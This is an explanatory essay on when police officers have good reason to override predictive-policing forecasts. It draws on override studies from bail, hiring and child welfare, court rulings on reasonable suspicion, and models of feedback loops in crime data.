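An officer's confidence is not a very reliable sign that the officer is right. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) reviews research showing that the surer people are of their first judgement, the less likely they are to accept advice that contradicts it. Their confidence rarely matches their accuracy closely. An officer who overrides only when certain will therefore override less often, but not necessarily in the right cases.

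### Stale records, wrong addresses and cancelled matches

A bar's closure is close to a "broken leg" for the aftershock model, meaning a fact the model lacks that overturns its forecast. Suppose three-quarters of box A's score still comes from past thefts from customers' cars. With the customers gone, A's chance drops from 4 per cent to about 1 per cent, level with B. That justifies leaving A, but not choosing B over other boxes. If the next box on the department's list has a 3 per cent forecast, the officer should go there.

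This override also stops being valid 12 months after the closure, when the old thefts have dropped out of the data and the forecast reflects the change. An officer who still marks the box down two years later is counting the closure twice. The override may become outdated sooner with HunchLab, which can use the locations of bars, if the department keeps the list current.

A wrongly mapped address is an even clearer case, because the officer does not have to estimate a likelihood ratio. Suppose the records system puts every burglary on a long road at its southern end, but an officer who took the reports knows the burglaries happened at the northern end. The model's estimate of the risk may be good, but the box is in the wrong place. The officer should move the 4 per cent to the northern end and patrol there. In Hagerstown, where crimes that people reported at a police station distorted the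 predictions, an officer who recognised the station on the map could have discounted that box in the same way. This kind of override is safer than most because somebody at a desk can check the officer's claim in a few minutes.

A cancelled football match matters most if the forecast took the match into account. Suppose the box by the stadium has a 1 per cent chance of a target crime on an ordinary evening and a 10 per cent chance on a match night. A model that uses the fixture list will forecast 10 per cent tonight, but the cancellation lowers the chance to 1 per cent. The aftershock model doesn't use the fixture list, so if one evening in ten is a match night, it will forecast something like the average, 1.9 per cent, every evening. If the match is cancelled, that forecast is too high by less than a percentage point. With this model, the officer's local knowledge is far more useful on nights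 when the match goes ahead.

### A homicide one block from the box

The two Philadelphia officers wanted their box moved after a homicide a block away. Ratcliffe and colleagues interpret the conversation as showing that the officers expected retaliatory shootings. That expectation was reasonable, because retaliatory shootings do happen in nearby blocks soon after a first one, and Ratcliffe and colleagues cite earlier research on the pattern.

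But the forecast probably already included the killing. HunchLab drew on real-time police data, its violent crime forecast covered homicides and shootings, and it modelled aftershocks. If the officers knew only that someone had died there last week, they may have had no new information. The software could have raised its estimate of the risk on the homicide block and still ranked three other squares in the district higher. Or the model could have given too little weight to retaliation. The officers had no way to tell which of these explained why the box stayed where it was.

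Patrol officers might add information about why the killing happened. If the victim belonged to a group in a feud, and the group's rivals met on a particular corner, the risk there could be several times what a model would estimate from the homicide record alone. If the victim had died in a domestic dispute and police had already arrested the partner, the officers should have expected less further violence than the model predicted. The field notes do not record whether the officers knew either of these things.

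Moving the patrol would also have sacrificed little coverage. The block was next to the box, so a crew could have covered both by widening its circuit. The crew would not have had to be very sure about retaliation to justify that change. Sending the only dedicated car across the district would have required much stronger evidence. The researchers did not report whether a retaliatory shooting followed, though a single outcome would not have settled who was right.

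### Judges and hiring managers who overruled a score

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues is one of the strongest tests of how well people override recommendations, because chance largely determined which judge heard a case. It covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Each defendant's risk score produced a recommendation to release or detain them before trial. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

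A judge may override an algorithm because they disagree with it about who is risky, or because they are stricter or more lenient. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80 per cent who had the lowest risk scores. They measured misconduct, meaning that a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested again.

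Nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But similar defendants went to different judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the results of the most lenient judges, who released nearly everyone below a given score, and extend the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent.

They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. They also estimate that 69 per cent did worse than they would have by picking the same number of defendants at random, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be a good deal lower. The misconduct rate was 15.9 per cent among the defendants whom judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if everybody had been released.

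The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm, probably not just by luck. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second fairly well. Years of experience did not predict which judges beat the algorithm. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to do so. This is only weak evidence against police intuition, because it was the only significant result among several judge characteristics and may be a coincidence.

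Both groups of judges overrode the score about equally often and used the facts in it similarly, but they handled facts outside it differently. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants with no phone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which was much help in predicting risk. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

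Vivid events also affected the weaker judges more. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a very serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' rate did not change noticeably. A police officer who has just been to a homicide may overreact in a similar way, though a killing provides some information about the next block, while a stranger's arrest provides almost none about another defendant.

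The judges' extra information was limited. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took less than five minutes. A patrol officer looking at a fenced-off alley has better evidence than that. So the bail study is strong evidence against overriding a score because of a general impression, but weaker evidence against acting on something the officer has seen.

Closer scrutiny may change how often people override without making them better at it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), a second study of bail, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but that misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

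Hiring managers did no better than most of the judges. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that used an online test to help fill low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The data covered 445 managers, about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires after testing began. An exception meant hiring a yellow or red applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired.

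The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because half of all workers left within 99 days and the companies had paid for weeks of training. Workers rated green stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If they had made exceptions only when they had useful extra information, their hires should have stayed longer. There was no sign that these workers made up for leaving sooner by being more productive, although only some of the companies measured productivity.

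This evidence is weaker than the bail study's. The researchers could not observe job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. Managers who made many exceptions may also have worked where good applicants were scarce, although Hoffman and colleagues adjusted for applicants' test scores. Because the study compares managers, it does not show that any particular exception was a mistake.

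### Screeners who noticed faulty scores

People did much better in a case where the score was wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, they had a risk score from 1 to 20. The system labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory to investigate, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation. The county later discovered that a fault had fed some wrong inputs into the score, often recording a family's past contact with public services as zero.

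In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory, but 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest.

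A correct score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that the staff were right. But the results of the investigations also suggest that the staff recognised families who needed help. Among investigated families with displayed scores in the same range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

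The staff could look at the correct records, which were still in the county's database, and listen to the caller, so they were not spotting the errors by instinct. They had also learned the job before the score existed. A comparable patrol officer knows the true address of a burglary or has seen that the bar is shut, rather than just feeling that the forecast is off. Even so, staff still investigated most of the cases with a mistaken mandatory label, and below the top range they showed little sign of noticing scores that were too high. This may be partly because most of the errors were small.

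The Allegheny staff look like an exception. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot do this reliably. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a distinction that may help reconcile these findings. They point out that a person can check whether a fact in the record is true, but not whether a crime will happen in the future. They also note that humans tend to predict people's future behaviour less accurately than statistical models do.

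### Who is more accurate to begin with

Results from many other fields suggest that people override well when they are better than the computer at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the computer's advice, much as a patrol officer does.

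On average, people and AI together beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely results are spread), but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Combining them improved on people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In one set of experiments, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 55 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, so the people's overrides did more harm than good. For photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone reached 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgement over the AI's, though their meta-analysis did not test this explanation directly.

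Officers are probably worse than a model at ranking hundreds of squares by risk, which would make that part of patrol resemble the hotel reviews. They are plainly better at judging whether an alley is still open. It would make sense for the software to rank the squares and for officers to check the facts behind the ranking. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but too uncertain to be much evidence for splitting the work.

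Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, with 1,955 results. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Performance was better in studies that divided the work between people and AI, although those studies may have differed in other ways. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations.

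The 2026 analysis left out simple predictive models, and patrol software is much closer to those than to a chatbot. It is still useful here because the same pattern appeared in an almost entirely different set of studies. The researchers checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

### The missing patrol study

None of the patrol studies in Philadelphia, Los Angeles, Kent, Shreveport or the Netherlands measured whether officers' overrides were right. Ratcliffe and colleagues recorded what officers thought of the predicted squares, but did not compare crime there with crime in the places the officers would have chosen. In Shreveport, a lieutenant or crime analyst chose among the predicted squares, and RAND did not report how much crime occurred in the rejected ones.

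A study of overrides would need officers to record, before each shift, where they would rather patrol and why. Researchers could then count reported crime there and in the place the forecast recommended, ideally on shifts when calls kept the patrol car away from both, so that patrol could not affect the result.

A study comparing the places officers chose with the boxes they rejected would have to be large. If crimes occurred on 2 per cent of shifts in the officers' places and 1 per cent in the rejected boxes, the officers would be twice as good as the software, but researchers would still need about 2,300 shifts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 20 officers each overriding the software once a week, that would take more than two years. Judging each officer separately would be even harder. The bail study had about 600 cases per judge and an outcome that occurred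 in roughly one case in six, yet its estimates were generally too imprecise to show how well an individual judge performed.

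## Reasons not to follow an accurate forecast

A forecast can correctly predict where crime will happen and still be a poor guide to where patrol will help. Earlier research in Philadelphia, which Ratcliffe described at the National Academies workshop, found that in the two weeks after a shooting, another one within 400 feet was 33 per cent more likely than expected. The project failed to prevent repeat shootings, mainly because the police did not have enough resources to act on the finding.

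The Bayesian rule for overrides compares only the chance of a crime in two places. An officer also has to consider how much crime a patrol would prevent, how serious that crime would be, and the patrol's downsides. So an officer may have good reason to leave a box even if they agree it is the riskiest place in the district.

### A colleague with a knifeman

Suppose an officer is parked in a box with a 4 per cent chance of a target crime over a 12-hour shift. A colleague two streets away radios for help with a man holding a knife, and the job will take half an hour. The chance of a target crime in the box during that half-hour is about 1 in 600, while the colleague is in danger now, so the officer should go. An officer who goes without waiting for a dispatcher's order is overriding the recommendation.

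Each absence does very little harm, but there is nearly always another call, and an officer who leaves for all of them will hardly patrol the box at all. Ratcliffe argued at the workshop that sending officers out only after a crime has happened is not a very effective way to prevent crime. Officers in Philadelphia were angry about missing calls of every kind, but some calls, such as a report of a bicycle stolen yesterday, can wait an hour.

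### Violence indoors

A forecast of assaults may accurately identify a block of flats where most of the assaults are by men attacking their partners at home, but a police car outside will probably deter few of these attacks. The law professor Andrew Ferguson told the workshop that he knew of no predictive policing aimed at crime within families. Still, a forecast of all assaults will include domestic ones unless the department removes them from the data.

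One reply is that officers sent to the area can visit a victim and will arrive sooner if somebody phones. Police can also sometimes reduce violence. A review presented at the workshop included a project that used health records to decide where to send police and use cameras. Hospital admissions for violence fell from 7 to 5 per 100,000 people there, and rose from 5 to 8 in the comparison areas. The figures do not separate the effect of patrol from that of the cameras.

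The review's lead author, Youngsub Lee, concluded from its six strongest studies that the police response has to suit the crime predicted. An officer who thinks a marked car is useless outside the flats therefore has a better reason to try another tactic there than to leave.

### A stolen bicycle and a stabbing

The published PredPol formula adds up crimes without weighting them by seriousness. If a department included both cycle thefts and stabbings, a square with six recent thefts would outrank one with two recent stabbings, other things being equal. An officer might reasonably prefer to patrol the square with the stabbings.

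Some forecasts predict social harm instead. In a 2021 trial by Carter and colleagues, the forecast combined crime records, drug overdoses and estimates of what each crime costs society. Every 10.4 minutes of patrol was associated with $38.60 less social harm, or about $220 an hour. Whether that is a good return depends on what an hour of patrol costs.

The most serious crimes are rare, so weighting by harm can let a single incident distort the ranking. If one stabbing counts as much as 200 thefts, it can put a square at the top of the list even if a similar crime is unlikely to happen there again. An officer who leaves a HunchLab box for a place with "worse" crime may also be adjusting for harm that the software has already weighted.

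### When patrol is a burden

Patrol also affects people who have done nothing wrong. In 1968 the US Supreme Court described even a limited search for weapons as "an annoying, frightening, and perhaps humiliating experience". Suppose the software predicts thefts from cars on a street beside a housing estate's basketball court. Patrolling the street every evening might prevent one or two thefts a year but lead officers to question the same teenagers every week. An officer who has watched this happen might decide that the patrol does more harm than good.

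But the estate's residents also own the cars, and they lose protection when officers leave. This matters much more where the crime is violent. Ratcliffe said that more than half of Philadelphia's shooting victims were shot within two blocks of home, and that over 90 per cent were not white. He saw prediction as a chance to help communities that the police had historically served badly.

The officer could also stay and leave the teenagers alone. Much of the burden on residents comes from what officers do in a box, so it is often a better reason to change how they patrol than to stop patrolling there. It justifies leaving only if residents find the police car itself oppressive, or if the officer cannot change how colleagues behave there.

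### From risk to benefit

All four reasons fit into an extended version of the ranking rule:

$$V = p \times s \times h - c$$

- $p$ is the chance of a target crime during the shift.
- $s$ is the share of those crimes that patrol would prevent.
- $h$ is the harm that one such crime causes.
- $c$ is the cost of patrol, including the burden on residents and any urgent work the officer has to leave undone.

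The table applies the rule to three places over 1,000 shifts. The numbers are invented, and the unit of harm is one cycle theft.

| Place | Crimes expected | Crimes prevented | Harm per crime | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station cycle racks | 40 thefts | 12 (30%) | 1 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Block of flats | 20 indoor stabbings | 0.2 (1%) | 50 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
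| Street of late bars | 10 stabbings | 1 (10%) | 50 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The cycle racks have the highest forecast probability and the bars the lowest, but patrolling the bars has the greatest net benefit. An ordinary patrol outside the flats does more harm than good.

This ranking is sensitive to its assumptions. If patrol prevents 5 per cent of the stabbings outside the bars instead of 10, the net benefit there drops to 5 and the cycle racks rank first again. If a stabbing is 500 times as bad as a cycle theft, even the flats rank above the racks, by 80 to 10. An officer in a patrol car can sometimes see that a crime is happening indoors, but cannot tell from there whether a stabbing should count as 50 or 500 times as bad as a cycle theft.

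### What happened when the boxes changed

The share of crime that patrol prevents is hard to measure, because software sends officers to places that already have more crime. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, got around this problem by using an administrative change in an unnamed American city of more than a million people. The city's police used PredPol, which marked 24 boxes per district for each shift. Officers were told to patrol these boxes in their usual way when they had time between calls.

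Until 20 November 2019, PredPol based the day shift's boxes on car break-ins, vehicle thefts, robberies, assaults and reports of gunfire. The department then added home and commercial burglary, which changed the boxes on officers' maps but not the maps' title. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could see where officers would have been sent under the old list of crimes.

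She compared crime in the old boxes before and after officers stopped receiving them. Some squares were on both lists, so she accounted for those that officers still received. She also adjusted for each square's usual level of crime, its recent crimes and changes across each district over time. The main comparison ran from May 2019 to the start of March 2020.

When officers received the boxes, there were about 2.9 fewer serious crimes (burglary, robbery, vehicle theft and aggravated assault) per 1,000 boxes, a reduction of roughly 30% relative to the average of 9.3. There was no sign that crime had moved to nearby areas. With the eight surrounding squares included, the reduction was 4.8 crimes per 1,000 boxes.

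The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost no reduction to 5.8 fewer crimes. The timing is also a weakness because officers received the old boxes in summer and autumn but not for most of the winter. Adjusting for district-wide changes would not remove a seasonal pattern found only in the riskiest squares.

The department also had no location records for its cars, so nobody knows how long officers spent in the boxes. The study therefore measures the effect of putting a box on the map. Reports of gunfire rose in the delivered boxes, which Jabri takes as a sign that police were present. This is possible because officers can report shots themselves, but a seasonal change could produce the same rise.

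As a check, she compared squares that only just became boxes with squares that only just missed. PredPol's risk scores were not available, so she trained a neural network to reconstruct them, and it identified the boxes correctly 92 per cent of the time. The estimated reduction was 5.0 crimes per 1,000 boxes, or 64 per cent. The boxes appear to have reduced crime under both methods, but the two estimates differ considerably in size.

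Even a 30% reduction prevents few crimes in any one place. At 2.9 crimes prevented per 1,000 boxes, a box that appeared on the map every day would have about one fewer serious crime a year. A district with 24 boxes a day would have about one fewer every two weeks.

Recorded traffic incidents rose by about 0.8 per 1,000 boxes, or roughly one for every four serious crimes prevented. The evidence for this rise is weaker than the evidence that serious crime fell. Police usually have to be present to find traffic offences, and officers have a lot of freedom over whom they stop.

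Jabri also estimated how many arrests there would have been if officers had not received the boxes, and how many more or fewer there were when they did:

| Arrests per 1,000 boxes | Black people: expected | Change | White people: expected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violence, in the box | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.41 | −0.34 |
| Serious violence, including surrounding squares | 1.95 | +0.47 | 0.94 | −0.64 |
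| Serious property crime, in the box | 1.27 | −0.89 | 0.55 | −0.55 |

For serious violence, the racial gap widened mainly because arrests of white people fell. The change in arrests of Black people was not statistically significant, either in the box itself or with the surrounding squares included. The difference between the two groups' proportional changes was significant with the surrounding squares included, but only borderline in the box itself. For property crime, arrests seem to have fallen for both groups, with no clear difference between them. There were too few arrests of Hispanic people to draw a conclusion.

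These figures should not be taken too literally, because the property estimate implies that none of the expected arrests of white people happened. That is hard to believe and suggests the estimate is based on very small numbers. The figures also cannot show whether patrols deterred white offenders more, or whether officers treated Black and white suspects differently.

Traffic arrests are more direct evidence of officers' choices. Arrests of Black people appeared to rise in the boxes, with no clear change for white or Hispanic people, and the proportional difference between Black and white people was statistically significant. Jabri concludes that there may be a trade-off between preventing crime and racial equity. Under the extended rule, the same patrol can therefore increase both the benefit and the harm.

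### A risky place and a suspicious person

Some of the harm from patrols comes from officers treating a forecast about a place as evidence against the people in it. Even an excellent forecast is almost no evidence about any one passer-by. Suppose a box has a 3 per cent chance of a crime during a shift, 200 people pass through, and any crime would have one offender. The chance that a given passer-by is that offender is about 1 in 6,700.

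In the United States, *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) allows an officer to briefly stop somebody on reasonable suspicion of criminal activity. This requires less evidence than an arrest, but the officer must be able to explain the suspicion, and a hunch is not enough.

The Supreme Court applied this rule to high-crime areas in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000). Sam Wardlow was standing in a part of Chicago known for drug dealing when he saw police cars and ran, and officers stopped him. The court said that being in such an area, "standing alone", does not justify a stop, but that officers may consider the area along with what a person does. It upheld this stop, by five votes to four, because Wardlow had also run.

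Ferguson (2012), in *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion*, expected courts to find that a forecast is never enough alone but could decide a doubtful case. His example came from Santa Cruz, California, where police were watching a parking garage that software had flagged as a likely site of car thefts. They saw two women looking into car windows and arrested them. One had an outstanding warrant and the other was carrying drugs. Looking into car windows might or might not justify a stop without a forecast, and the forecast makes it more suspicious. However, according to a local newspaper that Ferguson cites, police first stopped the women for breaking a trespass rule, which would have required no forecast.

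Another law professor, Fabio Arcila (2014), replied that people might be better off overall if courts excluded forecasts from decisions about suspicion. In practice, a court may be unable to check the forecasts. In *The Legal Risks of Big Data Policing*, Ferguson (2018) asked what would happen if nobody could judge an algorithm's accuracy, since a faulty forecast could then weaken constitutional protection in parts of a city.

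A forecast might still be better than the "high-crime area" label officers use now. Grunwald and Fagan's *The End of Intuition Based High Crime Areas* examined more than two million stops in New York from 2007 to 2012 and found that officers called almost every block in the city high-crime. Keene's *(Mis)judging Suspicion* (2026) reports that the label followed the race of the suspect and the neighbourhood more closely than crime rates. A forecast that covers one block for one shift would at least be harder to apply so broadly. But it would also give officers an official-looking reason for a stop, even though a precise forecast for a block is not evidence about anyone on it.

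Courts do not always separate an area's crime from the evidence against a person. Keene describes a case in which officers saw Otha Ray Flowers and another man sitting in a parked car outside an open convenience store for 10 to 15 seconds. At least five police vehicles then boxed them in, and officers found a gun. A federal appeals court upheld the stop in 2021 and repeatedly mentioned the area's crime. The dissenting judge, Jennifer Elrod, pointed out that the men could have been finishing a conversation or answering a text message.

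Another appeals court had decided the other way a year earlier. In *United States v. Curry*, Judge Floyd (2020) describes how police in Richmond, Virginia, sent officers to patrol the Creighton Court housing project after six shootings and two homicides in three months. One evening the officers heard gunfire and drove for about 35 seconds to where they thought it came from. They stopped several men who were walking away, including Billy Curry, who pointed towards where the shots had come from. After a struggle, the officers found a revolver on the ground.

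Police had no software forecast in this case, but they had predicted the place well, since somebody fired shots within a few blocks of the patrol. The government admitted that the officers had no reason to suspect Curry in particular. The Fourth Circuit ruled the stop unlawful, so prosecutors could not use the revolver as evidence. In a separate opinion, Chief Judge Roger Gregory wrote that police may use "smart policies" to choose which neighbourhoods to send officers to, but that what matters is how officers treat people there. He added that the officers had ignored the residents' directions and that the shooter got away.

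### Who decides what matters

These cases support letting officers override a recommendation because of the harm it would do, though who should have that authority is disputed. An officer who stops somebody has to explain the suspicion to a judge, and cannot justify it by saying that the computer chose the street. If officers are responsible for what happens in a box, they should arguably be free to decide that patrolling it would do more harm than good. They are also the only ones who can see what is happening there at the time, such as a funeral.

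However, answering for a stop is different from deciding how much weight to give bicycle thefts relative to stabbings. Ten years on patrol do not qualify an officer to decide that for a city, and residents cannot vote out a patrol officer as they can a mayor. If each officer chose different weights, the street of bars might have a patrol on Monday and none on Tuesday because the shift had changed, and some neighbourhoods could end up with less protection than others.

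The judges in Curry's case disagreed about predictive policing. In dissent, Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson called the ruling a "gut-punch to predictive policing" and warned that poor communities would have to fend for themselves. Judge Stephanie Thacker replied that predictive policing was "little more than racial profiling writ large", according to the ABA Journal's *4th Circuit spars over predictive policing*. Yet Wilkinson and Judge Gregory largely agreed about who should choose a policing strategy. In passages quoted in Techdirt's *Appeals Court Bashes Predictive Policing* (2020), Wilkinson thought states and localities could decide. Gregory left the meaning of "smart on crime" to the city council.

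Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, told the National Academies workshop that decisions about these tools need collective discussion. Lee added that the public can decide democratically only if it knows the tools' strengths and limits.

Elected bodies may never have considered the weights. The official in charge of PredPol in Jabri's city told her that the change to the list of crimes "came about randomly". The change altered which streets officers were asked to patrol, and they had little reason to notice. An officer who means to defer to public policy may instead be deferring to a setting that somebody in the department changed.

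That is a much stronger reason for councils and commanders to set the weights openly than for officers to set their own, since officers' choices would be even harder for the public to see. Officers should decide how to respond to things nobody could have known when the plan was made, such as a colleague in danger, and they can always decline to stop somebody when they lack good grounds. The officer on the street by the basketball court should normally keep patrolling, leave the teenagers alone, and tell the sergeant how the patrols are affecting them.

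## How overrides change the data and the measured accuracy of the model

An officer's choice of street affects later patrol recommendations because each night's crime records become part of the data for the next day's forecast. A feedback loop arises when patrols change the records used to decide where they go next. Most research on these loops assumes that officers go where the software sends them. In practice, officers override its recommendations, which can strengthen a loop, weaken it or start a new one.

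### From a garage block to the next map

Suppose the model recommends patrolling a row of shops, but an officer parks by a garage block four streets away instead. That evening the officer catches a man who has broken into two garages, and files two burglary reports. At four the next morning, the aftershock model recalculates its scores. If the garages had a background rate of two crimes a year, and each new crime adds 0.03 a day at first, their score rises from 0.0055 to about 0.060 expected crimes a day by the following evening. The shops are at 0.033, so the garages now rank higher and the next map recommends patrolling them. This change comes only from the officer's own reports, so it isn't independent evidence that the override was right.

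The override changed the data only if nobody else would have reported the burglaries. If the owners would have phoned the police in the morning, the model would have received the same two records. If the caretaker had given up reporting forced locks, the override added two true records that the model would otherwise have lacked. But the model still has no records from other garage blocks where locks go unreported and no officer was watching, so it may now rank this block too high compared with those.

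Meanwhile, the shops had no patrol. A theft that a police car would have deterred may now happen, and the report of it will raise the shops' score. The effect of one evening is tiny. Based on Jabri's estimate of how many serious crimes PredPol's boxes prevented, ignoring one box would add about 0.003 such crimes to the records. An override that a whole team repeats for months has a much larger effect.

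### Discovered crime and the two-area example

Patrol adds discovered crime to the records, which is crime recorded because an officer was there to see it. It also lowers the recorded count by preventing some crimes that victims would have reported.

To isolate the first effect, suppose areas A and B each have 10 reported crimes a week, and each patrol shift discovers 0.4 more. The software recommends five shifts in each area, but officers prefer A and override two of the shifts in B. The model then assigns every shift to whichever area had more recorded crime the week before.

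| Week | Shifts in A | Shifts in B | Recorded crimes in A | Recorded crimes in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 12.8 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 10 |

Without the overrides, both areas would have had 12 recorded crimes in the first week. Two overridden shifts were enough to make A look worse, and the model's response more than doubled the gap. A will have more recorded crimes every week from then on, although the two areas have the same amount of crime.

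The rule for allocating patrols causes much of the imbalance. If the model instead divided the shifts in proportion to recorded crime, A would get 5.3 of the 10 shifts in the second week and 5.1 in the third, and the imbalance would soon disappear. Software that marks only the 20 highest squares is closer to the all-or-nothing rule, because a square that just misses the list gets no recommended patrol.

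The European Union's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2022) simulated a city with a similar cut-off. All 25 neighbourhoods had the same true crime rate, but five began with 50 per cent more recorded crime. After a simulated year of patrols concentrated on the top five, the model's estimates had risen for those five and fallen for the rest. The result depends partly on the strong assumption that a police visit makes a crime five times as likely to be detected.

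### When prevention makes a good forecast look wrong

Now suppose that each patrol shift prevents 0.3 reported crimes and discovers no new ones. Without any patrol, A would have 12 crimes next week and B would have 10. The model correctly recommends A, and officers spend all ten shifts there. The records then show 9 crimes in A and 10 in B, so the recommendation appears to have been wrong.

If the officers had overridden the recommendation and spent the week in B, the records would have shown 12 crimes in A and 7 in B, and the forecast would have looked very accurate. A department that judges its software by where crime was reported could therefore rate it as more accurate when officers override its recommendations.

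*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that affect their own outcomes, gives a hospital example of the same problem. A model warns that a patient is likely to be readmitted, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The outcome makes the warning look mistaken even though it was useful.

The next forecast may also be worse. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, point out that a model that does not account for deterrence could move patrols away from neighbourhoods where they are deterring crime, because successful patrols reduce the number of reports. Crime may return once the patrols leave. A model that uses a full year of records would respond slowly, while one that uses only the past week could keep sending patrols back and forth.

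Which effect is larger depends on the type of crime. Victims report many burglaries, but officers rarely see one, so patrol will mostly reduce burglary records. Drug possession has no victim to report it, so patrol will mostly increase possession records. Jabri concludes from the fall in serious crime and the apparent rise in traffic incidents that the direction of a feedback loop depends on which crimes a department includes in the forecast.

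### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known demonstration of a feedback loop driven by discovered crime is a simulation of Oakland, California. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug crime with estimates of where drug users lived. They made the estimates by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's residents.

Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the drug arrests in police records were concentrated in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published model on the police records for every day of 2011, it mostly flagged squares that were already over-represented in those records.

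They then added a feedback loop. Whenever the model flagged a square, they increased the number of crimes recorded there by 20 per cent and gave the model the new total. The gap between the predicted crime rates in flagged squares and elsewhere kept widening, compared with a run without the extra crimes.

The 20 per cent was an assumption, and patrols in the simulation never prevented a crime. Critics also objected that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum replied, in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession. This makes home addresses a more reasonable guide to where people use drugs. But officers on patrol cannot see into homes, so they would discover more drug crime where people use drugs outdoors, even if they divided their time evenly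 between areas.

Lum also argues that the loop does not depend on the survey being right. Even if a model starts with representative records, patrols that follow its forecasts and find extra crime will make the records unrepresentative. That argument is sound for crimes that officers discover, but it does not show how fast the distortion would grow in a real city.

### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why such loops occur. An urn contains red balls for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random decides where the only officer goes. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too.

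If the two areas have the same crime rate, the urn does not reliably settle at an equal split. Its long-run share of red balls depends on the starting balls and on chance. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to end up at any split, from almost all red to almost all black.

If the crime rates differ even slightly, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime. Suppose the officer has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a crime on a visit to A and 11 per cent on a visit to B. When B's share of the balls is $x$, its expected share of new balls is:

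$$\frac{0.11x}{0.11x + 0.10(1-x)}$$

When the urn is evenly split, B gets 52.4 per cent of the new balls. Its share of new balls is always a little higher than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps rising towards 100 per cent. Ensign and colleagues wanted each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime, which would give B only 52.4 per cent.

The drift towards B can be very slow. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and follows its average path, it takes about 30,000 discovered crimes for B to have twice as many balls as A. An officer who discovers one crime roughly every ten days would need about 800 years. The drift is faster when old records drop out, because fewer of them remain to hold the shares steady. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day. They used estimated drug crime in the two Oakland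 areas with the most recorded incidents. The busier area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically all of them.

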